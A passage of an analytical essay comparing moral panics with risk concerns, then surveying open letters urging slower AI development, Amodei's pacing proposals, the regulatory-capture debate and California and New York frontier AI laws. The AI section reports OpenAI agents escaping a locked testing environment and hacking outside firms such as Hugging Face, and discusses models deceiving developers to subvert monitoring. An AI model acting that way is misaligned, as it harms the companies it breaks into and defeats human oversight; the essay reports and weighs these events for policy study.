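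Journalists raised the alarm first, and from 1995 to early 1997 they relied heavily on government and police sources. Pressure groups became more important later, and the press began to portray some of the people who had first raised the alarm as deluded or incompetent.

In the summer of 2000 the *News of the World* campaigned for public access to information about convicted sex offenders. Cohen reports that it published the names, photographs and addresses of 79 of them in two weeks. On one estate near Portsmouth, crowds of up to 300 marched on the homes of alleged paedophiles every night for a week. Concern that was partly about a new technology had contributed to vigilante action against individuals.

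The coverage did not divide by who claimed expertise either. The Church of England and children's charities commented alongside programmers and service providers, and moral campaigners and technical experts answered questions from each other's fields. Newspapers printed survey figures, such as the proportion of children who had met an online contact in person, that looked like risk assessment but also served to alarm readers.

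Ungar's last contrast, that risks lie in the future and so cannot be exaggerated, worked no better. Reporters constantly predicted what the internet would become, including that it would create "computer junkies". Cohen had already found that moral panics normally include predictions of worse to come.

The responses, too, combined crackdowns with precautions. Cavanagh cites research by Philip Jenkins on new police methods against child pornography online, including wiretapping and entrapment, which the authorities regarded as legitimate extensions of police power. Jenkins wondered whether judges would have reasoned the same way about a less emotive crime. Newspapers demanded that service providers police their networks, and parents and employers installed filtering software. The software revealed previously hidden behaviour, which seemed to confirm the original fear, and it raised a new worry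 about surveillance.

Cavanagh quotes articles but does not count them, so she can show that both kinds of blame appeared together but not how often. Several of her quotations date from 2002 to 2004, after the period she set out to study. Her main example also suits her argument, because it combines a new technology with a crime that nearly everyone condemns. Press coverage of nuclear waste might have fitted Ungar's contrasts better. Still, Ungar presented these contrasts as a way to distinguish two kinds of anxiety, and they failed in a large and important case.

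### Prosecuting people for a health risk

HIV is the reverse case, a health risk that governments met partly with criminal law. Many measures were ordinary precautions. From 1985, for example, American and British blood services tested donations for signs of the virus. This rule applied to institutions and cast no suspicion on any particular donor.

But legislators and prosecutors also pursued individuals. In 1990 the United States Congress required states receiving certain AIDS grants to have criminal laws adequate to prosecute people who knew they had HIV and intentionally exposed others to it. Many states passed HIV-specific laws, some of which allowed convictions even when no one had been infected. England had no such statute, so prosecutors used an 1861 assault law against people who had recklessly infected a sexual partner.

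Cohen observed that people tied the risk of AIDS to moral failure from the beginning, which partly explains why the criminal law seemed appropriate. But deliberately infecting someone is a serious wrong on almost any moral view, so prosecuting it need not be a sign of panic. A law that punishes exposure even when infection was very unlikely is harder to defend on those grounds. Lawmakers who cared mainly about transmission would have had good reason to make the offence depend on how likely infection was.

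### Have risk and moral judgement converged?

Ungar thought that disputes about risk were displacing moral panics. In a 2003 article, *Risk and panic in late modernity*, Hier replied that the two were converging. As Cavanagh summarises the argument, people combine a rational assessment of danger with the moral ideas of their community, so risk itself becomes a moral matter. Hier therefore expects panics to become more common if risk spreads into more of daily life and brings moral judgement with it.

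Hier worked out a mechanism for this in other articles, and Rohloff and Wright explain it using his example of drinking. Public campaigns ask each person to drink responsibly. That advice makes sense only in contrast to a harmful other, the drunk driver, who need not be anyone in particular. Most of the time, people manage their own risk and the harmful other stays abstract. Sometimes an identifiable person or group comes to fill that role, and the public turns from individual self-control to collective defense against them. Hier calls this a moral panic and regards it as a fairly routine breakdown in how society regulates conduct.

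HIV fits this account well. Health campaigns asked everyone to practise safer sex, while a person who knew they were infected and did not take precautions came to be seen as a harmful outsider whom a court could punish. Comics fit less well because, although campaigners asked parents to supervise what their children read, the senators refused to let publishers shift the responsibility to parents, and companies faced the strictest rules.

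Critcher objects, according to Rohloff and Wright, that Hier's theory could apply to almost any topic. If every campaign about drinking, diet or driving is a form of moral regulation, Hier needs to explain why only a few become panics. Hier also declines to judge whether a reaction is right or wrong. This frees him from the charge of debunking concerns he dislikes, but his theory cannot be used to judge whether a fear is exaggerated, which is the question most people have in mind when they call something a panic.

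Cavanagh goes further than Hier, concluding that risk and moral panic are selective framings of the same social anxiety, and that one cannot replace the other because they were never separate. Reporters who use what she calls a technocratic frame look for a single new factor, usually a technology, that has upset a balance. They can then present a murder as a story about internet pornography, as the *Daily Mail* did under the headline "Killed by the Internet", whereas reporters using a moral frame would present it as a story about a wicked man. She adds that panics and risks seem different partly because British and American scholars have used different theories to study similar events.

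She is right that newspapers can frame the same event in either way, but that does not make the distinction useless. She could not have stated her own best finding, that a folk devil can increase the blame on institutions, without separating the two kinds of blame.

The frames also affect different people in different ways. A distributor who had to submit a film for classification lost money and perhaps some scenes, while a teenager denied bail by the Brighton magistrates spent days in prison. Judging whether a response is fair requires knowing which of these is happening, even if the same newspaper stories encouraged both.

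Cohen gives a further reason to keep the categories apart. People discussing child abuse or street crime strongly resist the language of probability, and telling them that they are unlikely to become victims does little to console them. With food or vaccines, most participants at least recognise arguments about probability as relevant. This is a difference of degree, and HIV shows how easily it can disappear.

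The distinction between precaution and crackdown works better for the parts of a response than for whole episodes. A researcher can call the Comics Code precautionary, and the marches near Portsmouth part of a crackdown, without first deciding whether there was a panic in America in 1954 or in Britain in 2000.

### What a response can prove

These cases show that we can't simply infer the nature of a concern from the response to it. Industry rules may still be some evidence against a panic, depending on how much more often they follow a genuine concern about risk than a panic.

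In an invented example, 100 scares were moral panics and 100 were concerns about risk, and 40 per cent of the panics and 80 per cent of the risk concerns led to rules for an industry.

| | Moral panics | Risk concerns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led to industry rules | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Did not | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Before looking at the response, an observer should assume an even chance that a given scare was a panic. If the scare led to industry rules, it is one of the 120 in the top row, of which 40 were panics, so the chance falls to one third. Industry rules are some evidence against a panic, but an observer who concludes from them that the concern was not a panic will still be wrong one time in three.

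The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone with good reason to put the chance of a panic at 80 per cent would lower it only to 67 per cent on seeing the same rules. People with different starting estimates can therefore disagree about whether the concern is a panic even if they agree about what the response shows.

Even this probably overstates the evidence when a scare is about a commercial product. Legislators could regulate the publishers and distributors of comics and videos, but the Mods and Rockers had no manufacturer to regulate. Suppose that, among scares about products, 75 per cent of panics and 80 per cent of risk concerns lead to industry rules. Finding such rules would then lower the chance that a scare was a panic only from 50 to about 48 per cent, because the rules would mostly reflect the existence of an industry to regulate.

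A mixed response is even harder to interpret. If crackdowns were twice as common after panics as after risk concerns, and industry rules were half as common, an observer who started at even odds and saw both responses would still be at even odds, provided the two occurred independently within each group. The comics scare produced both an industry code and criminal laws in thirteen states, so under these assumptions the response would not help the observer tell whether the scare was a panic.

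Nobody has the real percentages, and they would be difficult to collect. Researchers who look for panics where there were crackdowns will underestimate how often industry rules follow panics. The calculation also treats panics and risk concerns as mutually exclusive, although a society can exaggerate a real risk. Garland similarly warns against crediting panics about child abuse with all the supervision and suspicion that now surround contact with children, because the abuse is real and would have led to efforts at control even without exaggerated reporting.

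The factual claims people make during a scare can be much better evidence of whether it was a panic than the law that follows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 60 per cent of panics but only 10 per cent of risk concerns, campaigners keep repeating a claim after it has been disproved. Finding such a claim would raise the probability of a panic from 50 to about 86 per cent. In the Bulger case, the police could test the claim about *Child's Play 3* by checking the families' video rentals.

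## Open letters and calls to slow AI development

Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of AI companies have publicly called for limits on how fast AI develops. Open letters are not binding, but they record what worried people wanted done, and who wanted it, before legislators and lobbyists changed the request.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that was public and verifiable. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but they did not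 explain how a government would enforce one.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The developer would have to meet this standard, as a prosecutor does in a criminal trial, which is close to the strongest form of precaution.

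The signatories asked for a halt that applied only to the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4, not to AI research in general. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in New Lines Magazine, described the request more broadly, as an immediate halt to AI development.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had given the Institute money. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Within a year, though, Google and Anthropic had released models that rivalled GPT-4, and Musk had started his own AI company.

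Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers would have learned little from the extra time because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a research pause, but it is weaker against the signatories' other request, that developers help policymakers build up regulation, since regulators could have started that work with the models they had.

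### One sentence about extinction, May 2023

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause, law or deadline, or propose any means of enforcement.

That is probably why such different people could sign it. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had announced earlier that month that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the risks.

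Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think such warnings have influenced policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission chose Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center also helped draft a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed. The statement's contribution to these events is unclear, because Bengio was already one of the most cited scientists in the field and the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021.

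### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's second major appeal was much more demanding than its first. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. They set no end date, but said the prohibition should last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They did not specify who would declare that consensus, or who would stop a company or country that went ahead anyway.

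The condition about public support goes beyond the strong form of precaution. A drug company that proves its product safe and effective does not also need public support to sell it. Under the statement, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it. The signatories were treating superintelligence partly as a political choice about what sort of world to live in. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) lists mass unemployment and the loss of freedom and dignity among their stated fears.

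More than 800 people had signed by the day of release, 22 October, and the total later passed 50,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. The Institute's polling found that 64 per cent favoured such a prohibition and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. The poll deserves some suspicion because a campaigner ran it, but careful wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Governments did not adopt the prohibition.

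### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Everyone who signed the next appeal, published on 28 July 2026, worked for a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that in June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code. On 21 July, a week before the appeal, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

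The employees wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, the employees asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

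The frontier AI developers wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so they set no duration for a pause. They also specified no enforcement, because the means of enforcement were among the things they wanted governments to develop. One example would be a way for the United States and China to check that neither was secretly training a more powerful model.

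The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes a count by company, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
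|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Only about one in 25 employees at these three companies had signed, so the letter did not represent the workforce as a whole. But senior people were well represented among the signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the appeal as companies.

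The signatories wanted different things. Among the OpenAI employees whose comments Mowshowitz collects, Leo Gao described a deadly race that the world had to slow down to survive. Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. A third, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences. All three could sign because preparing for a slowdown does not commit anyone to slowing down.

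Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was too soft. It opens with the statement that a good future with AI is possible but not guaranteed. Soares replied that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization was 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. He said that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

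The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wanted to go further. In a letter of 4 September that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they urged the companies to pace development together until safety research caught up. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's slowdown and his plan for a law

On 12 September Amodei called for companies to start slowing down, for two reasons. He said AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also said the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

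Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as some banks do with the supervisors who work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought even a year or two of extra time for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want anyone to stop training models.

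Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, went on two television programmes that Sunday to oppose a moratorium and argue that companies were responsible for making their products safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and promised to police themselves.

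In 1954, American comics publishers wrote their own code to avoid legislation. AI companies were now asking for legislation, while politicians were recommending self-regulation.

Amodei tried again on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that Congress write a law around five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

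1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
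3. Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

VandeHei and Allen report a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These delays presumably put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but the difference between 14 days and 60 illustrates Amodei's argument that voluntary restraint is not enough. A company that waits much longer than its rivals will fall behind them.

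The other companies responded with their own proposals. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Terry (2026) was less receptive, presenting the essay in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* as a chief executive's request that the government impose his own rules on everyone else. Congress had passed no new law on the subject by early December, though Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised to make AI a priority.

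### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", economists' term for regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, which a company must pay whatever its size, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

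If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance. A startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent and might well give up, so the large company could gain from the rule even if it made nobody safer.

This works only if the startup has to comply. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, which few startups can afford to train, so a great deal depends on which models a law covers. Sacks seems to accept this. In October he complained about a bill Anthropic had drafted that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.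 He has a point, because as computing gets cheaper, much smaller companies will be able to train models above a fixed threshold that only giants can reach today. Legislators could raise the threshold over time, although safety advocates would object that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

A second version of the charge, which Sacks did not make, is harder to answer. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage, which is why coordination might succeed where the 2023 letter failed. But competition law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which competitors improve their products more slowly so that none loses its position. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. A public authority that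 set the pace could reduce the danger of a cartel, provided the companies did not end up controlling the authority.

Sacks advised worried companies to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks preferred product liability to a system of government approval. His advice does not address the problem Amodei and the July signatories had described, that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not.

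Suspicion of the companies can also lead people to support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny the need for regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't be left to design it. If the worry is that companies will write rules to suit themselves, having someone else write the rules addresses it more directly than having none.

### How much precaution the appeals demanded

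All these appeals are requests for precaution rather than a crackdown. Developers and governments would have to change their conduct before a catastrophe. The signatories mostly blame competition, in which each company behaves recklessly because the others do. They identify no deviant group and do not ask for anyone to be arrested, expelled or fined. The appeals differ on what should happen while nobody knows whether a system is safe.

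| Appeal | What happens while safety is in doubt | Form of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies stop training larger models for at least six months | Strong but temporary |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not specified | Weak |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Strong, with no end date |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Development continues while governments prepare ways to slow it | Weak |
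| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Development continues with tests and waiting periods, and the government may block a model | Between weak and strong |

Amodei's plan falls in the middle because a company would have to submit its model for testing, but the government would apparently need to find an unacceptable risk before blocking it. Under the strong form, doubt about the model's safety would be enough to block it.

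A prohibition on superintelligence would eventually need penalties, because someone might break it. This strongest form of precaution would then use some of the tools of a crackdown, as New York did in 1955 when it threatened publishers of crime comics with prison. But its targets would be companies with billions of dollars and excellent lawyers, unlike the teenagers targeted in some earlier crackdowns.

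### An inverted panic?

A call for precaution does not prove that the fear behind it is reasonable. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that alarm about AI is an inverted moral panic. In the panics Cohen studied, editors and politicians denounced a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix say the main alarmists about AI are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of AI companies, and that their target is an imaginary, almost human version of the companies' own software.

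They think the companies benefit in several ways. Anyone who warns that a product could destroy civilization also advertises how powerful it is, which attracts investment. The warning helps justify building quickly, before China does. It makes industry insiders seem like the only people competent to decide what happens next. Licensing and computing thresholds may hold back smaller competitors. While people argue about extinction, they give less attention to energy, water, surveillance, working conditions and the use of other people's writing and art.

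New Lines Magazine had made a simpler version of this argument about the 2023 letter, observing that warnings of a technological apocalypse kept Musk in the news and improved his image as a futurist. The magazine conceded that he might also believe the warnings.

The record of who signed what gives the argument some support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which required nothing of them. They did not sign the pause letter or the call to prohibit superintelligence, either of which would have interrupted their business. One would expect this if they wanted the prestige of a dangerous product without the restrictions, but also if they sincerely thought that AI is dangerous and that a pause would fail, as Amodei says he does. The November plan fits the cynical explanation less well, since a government could use it to block Anthropic's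 next model.

The history fits even less well. New Lines traces the idea of an AI apocalypse to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and whose members were not selling chatbots. A nonprofit organized the letters of March 2023 and October 2025. Executives led the public alarm in autumn 2026, when Luccioni and LaCroix were writing, but they were repeating a warning that outsiders had given for years.

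Fear of extinction also seems unlikely to have crowded out other complaints. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves describe a wave of protests and local halts to data-centre construction in 2026, the year executives' warnings were loudest. There might have been even more without the talk of extinction, but they offer no evidence of that.

They are more persuasive about responsibility. If people blame rogue agents for the Hugging Face incident, they may forget to ask why OpenAI's security failed. But their own description of the incident is oddly mild. They write that the agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets", whereas Axios reported that the agents had broken into other companies' systems. The agents' behavior can be alarming even if OpenAI is at fault for the security failure.

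The inverted account doesn't compare the fear with the danger. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that superintelligence does not exist and may never exist, which is true but does not refute a forecast. Without a folk devil, the charge of moral panic rests mostly on the claim that the fear is exaggerated, so that claim needs better evidence.

Bareis and his colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Several of the papers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, although an AI system could presumably cause a disaster without being conscious. This is fair criticism of that literature, but it does not show that the best arguments are weak. Bareis and his colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, almost two years before the incidents that alarmed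 Amodei, and they left out the blogs, books and commentaries that they say dominate the debate.

### The columnists and the poll

In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "this is becoming a panic", and Trump called the alarm a hoax. The same month, Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, compared the alarm to the Salem witch trials and the Covid lockdowns.

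Josh Hammer, a conservative columnist, based his case partly on a poll by the news organization Politico, in which he says 63 per cent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". He called this a sea change in less than a year, because a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research had found Americans roughly evenly divided among supporting data centres, opposing them and having no firm view.

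Those two polls cannot show a change, since their questions were about different things. Someone could have feared extinction and welcomed a data centre in both years. Hammer gives neither the exact wording of Politico's question nor the sample size. Even taken at face value, his figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought the outcome was, because a person who thinks AI has the potential to destroy humanity may put the chance at 1 per cent or at 90 per cent. Most people would presumably say that nuclear weapons have the same potential, and nobody would call that view hysterical. The poll is decent evidence that concern was widespread but not that it was exaggerated, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic include both.

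Hammer, Luccioni and LaCroix all noticed that the industry was spreading alarm about its own product. Hammer thought this was such terrible marketing that business schools should teach it as a warning, while Luccioni and LaCroix thought it was sophisticated marketing. Their disagreement suggests that the commercial benefit is less obvious than either side assumes.

In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), Michael Lind is more concerned with the remedy. He argues that AI is a collection of tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, not a single thing, and that existing laws can deal with each tool after some modification. He is pleased that Trump and Lina Khan, a combative regulator under President Biden, both emphasize existing laws. Luccioni and LaCroix also deny that "AI" names one kind of technology, and they warn that laws written for "AI" in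 general will fail.

The objection is a good one against a law that covers everything from spam filters to chatbots. It has less force against these appeals, whose signatories mostly specified a much smaller class, such as models more powerful than GPT-4 or systems that automate AI research. In preferring existing law, Lind also assumes that courts can deal with the harm afterwards. That is reasonable for a defective medical device, but it will not reassure someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe.

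### Warnings from people who stand to gain

Many signatories had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate, so the marketing explanation does not apply to them. Bengio is an academic, Hinton gave up his job at Google, and the religious leaders had no apparent stake in Anthropic's sales. These signatories could still be mistaken, or could have trusted experts who were.

Executives may raise alarm about AI to increase the value of their shares, though doing so has also hurt them politically. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed the most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees trying only to raise the value of their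 shares would be unlikely to ask for that.

A self-interested warning can still be true. A locksmith who tells a customer that her door is easy to force wants to sell her a lock, but he may be right about the door. His interest is a reason to check it. The same applies to Amodei, who benefits if people think his company's models are extraordinarily powerful and its managers unusually responsible.

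Some of his claims can be checked. He gave a date range for his fear about a swarm of agents, ending in September 2027. If no such attack happens by then, that would not quite refute him, because he wrote only that a swarm *could* be capable of one, but researchers can test what groups of agents can do in a closed environment. Other claims, such as how fast AI is improving itself inside Anthropic, depend on information that the company controls. Embedded evaluators would help check those, provided they were free to publish their findings whether a company had exaggerated a danger or hidden one.

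## Laws for developers of the most powerful models

Legislators began writing rules for frontier AI developers well before Amodei asked Congress for a law. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025. New York and Illinois have similar acts that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. All of these laws place duties on developers before a catastrophe happens, but only the European one lets a regulator take a model off the market because it is dangerous.

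### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

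The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

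The final version of the bill required developers to take reasonable care. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, overstates this by listing "strict liability" among the bill's terms, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong.

The ban on risky releases made SB 1047 precautionary, though not in the strongest sense. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing the kind of official approval that a medicine requires before it can be sold.

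Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Fisher Phillips attributes the veto to fears for California's competitiveness, but Newsom's own message focused on the bill's scope. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did agree with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he accepted precaution in its weak form.

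SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It concentrates on big developers at least as much as SB 1047 did, so his objection about scope does not explain why he signed it. The bills differ mainly in what they require developers to do, and that probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests.

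### California's disclosure law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law, and as a weaker sequel to SB 1047. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

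The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

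Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a short transparency report when they release it and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies above the revenue threshold must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

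A large developer must both publish its framework and comply with it, which makes the promises in it legally binding. For example, a company that has promised to hold back any model that could help a novice make a pathogen would break the law by releasing such a model.

The weakness is that the company decides what to promise, and promising less gives it less to violate. It can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. American comics publishers also wrote their own rules in 1954, but they at least shared one code and paid outsiders to check comics against it before publication.

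The fines under SB 53 are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger companies. Frontier developers below the threshold face no fine, so a well-funded start-up could train an enormous model and fail to report an incident without facing a penalty under the act. New York and Illinois have copied this gap.

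The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers:

- access to or theft of model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

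The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 might not qualify. No injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes. Perhaps they had, but lawyers could dispute that at length. An act meant to give governments early warning should cover such a case clearly.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It also asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* is more favourable and describes the act as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. Both assessments are reasonable, but Brookings'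 holds only if someone uses the evidence. Developers submit incident reports confidentially through a state portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public receives an anonymized summary once a year.

Whistleblowers may be more useful than the reports. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This is the act's only provision that puts a heavy burden of proof on the developer, and it concerns the treatment of staff rather than the safety of a model.

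### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature initially wanted a law closer to SB 1047. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill of 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

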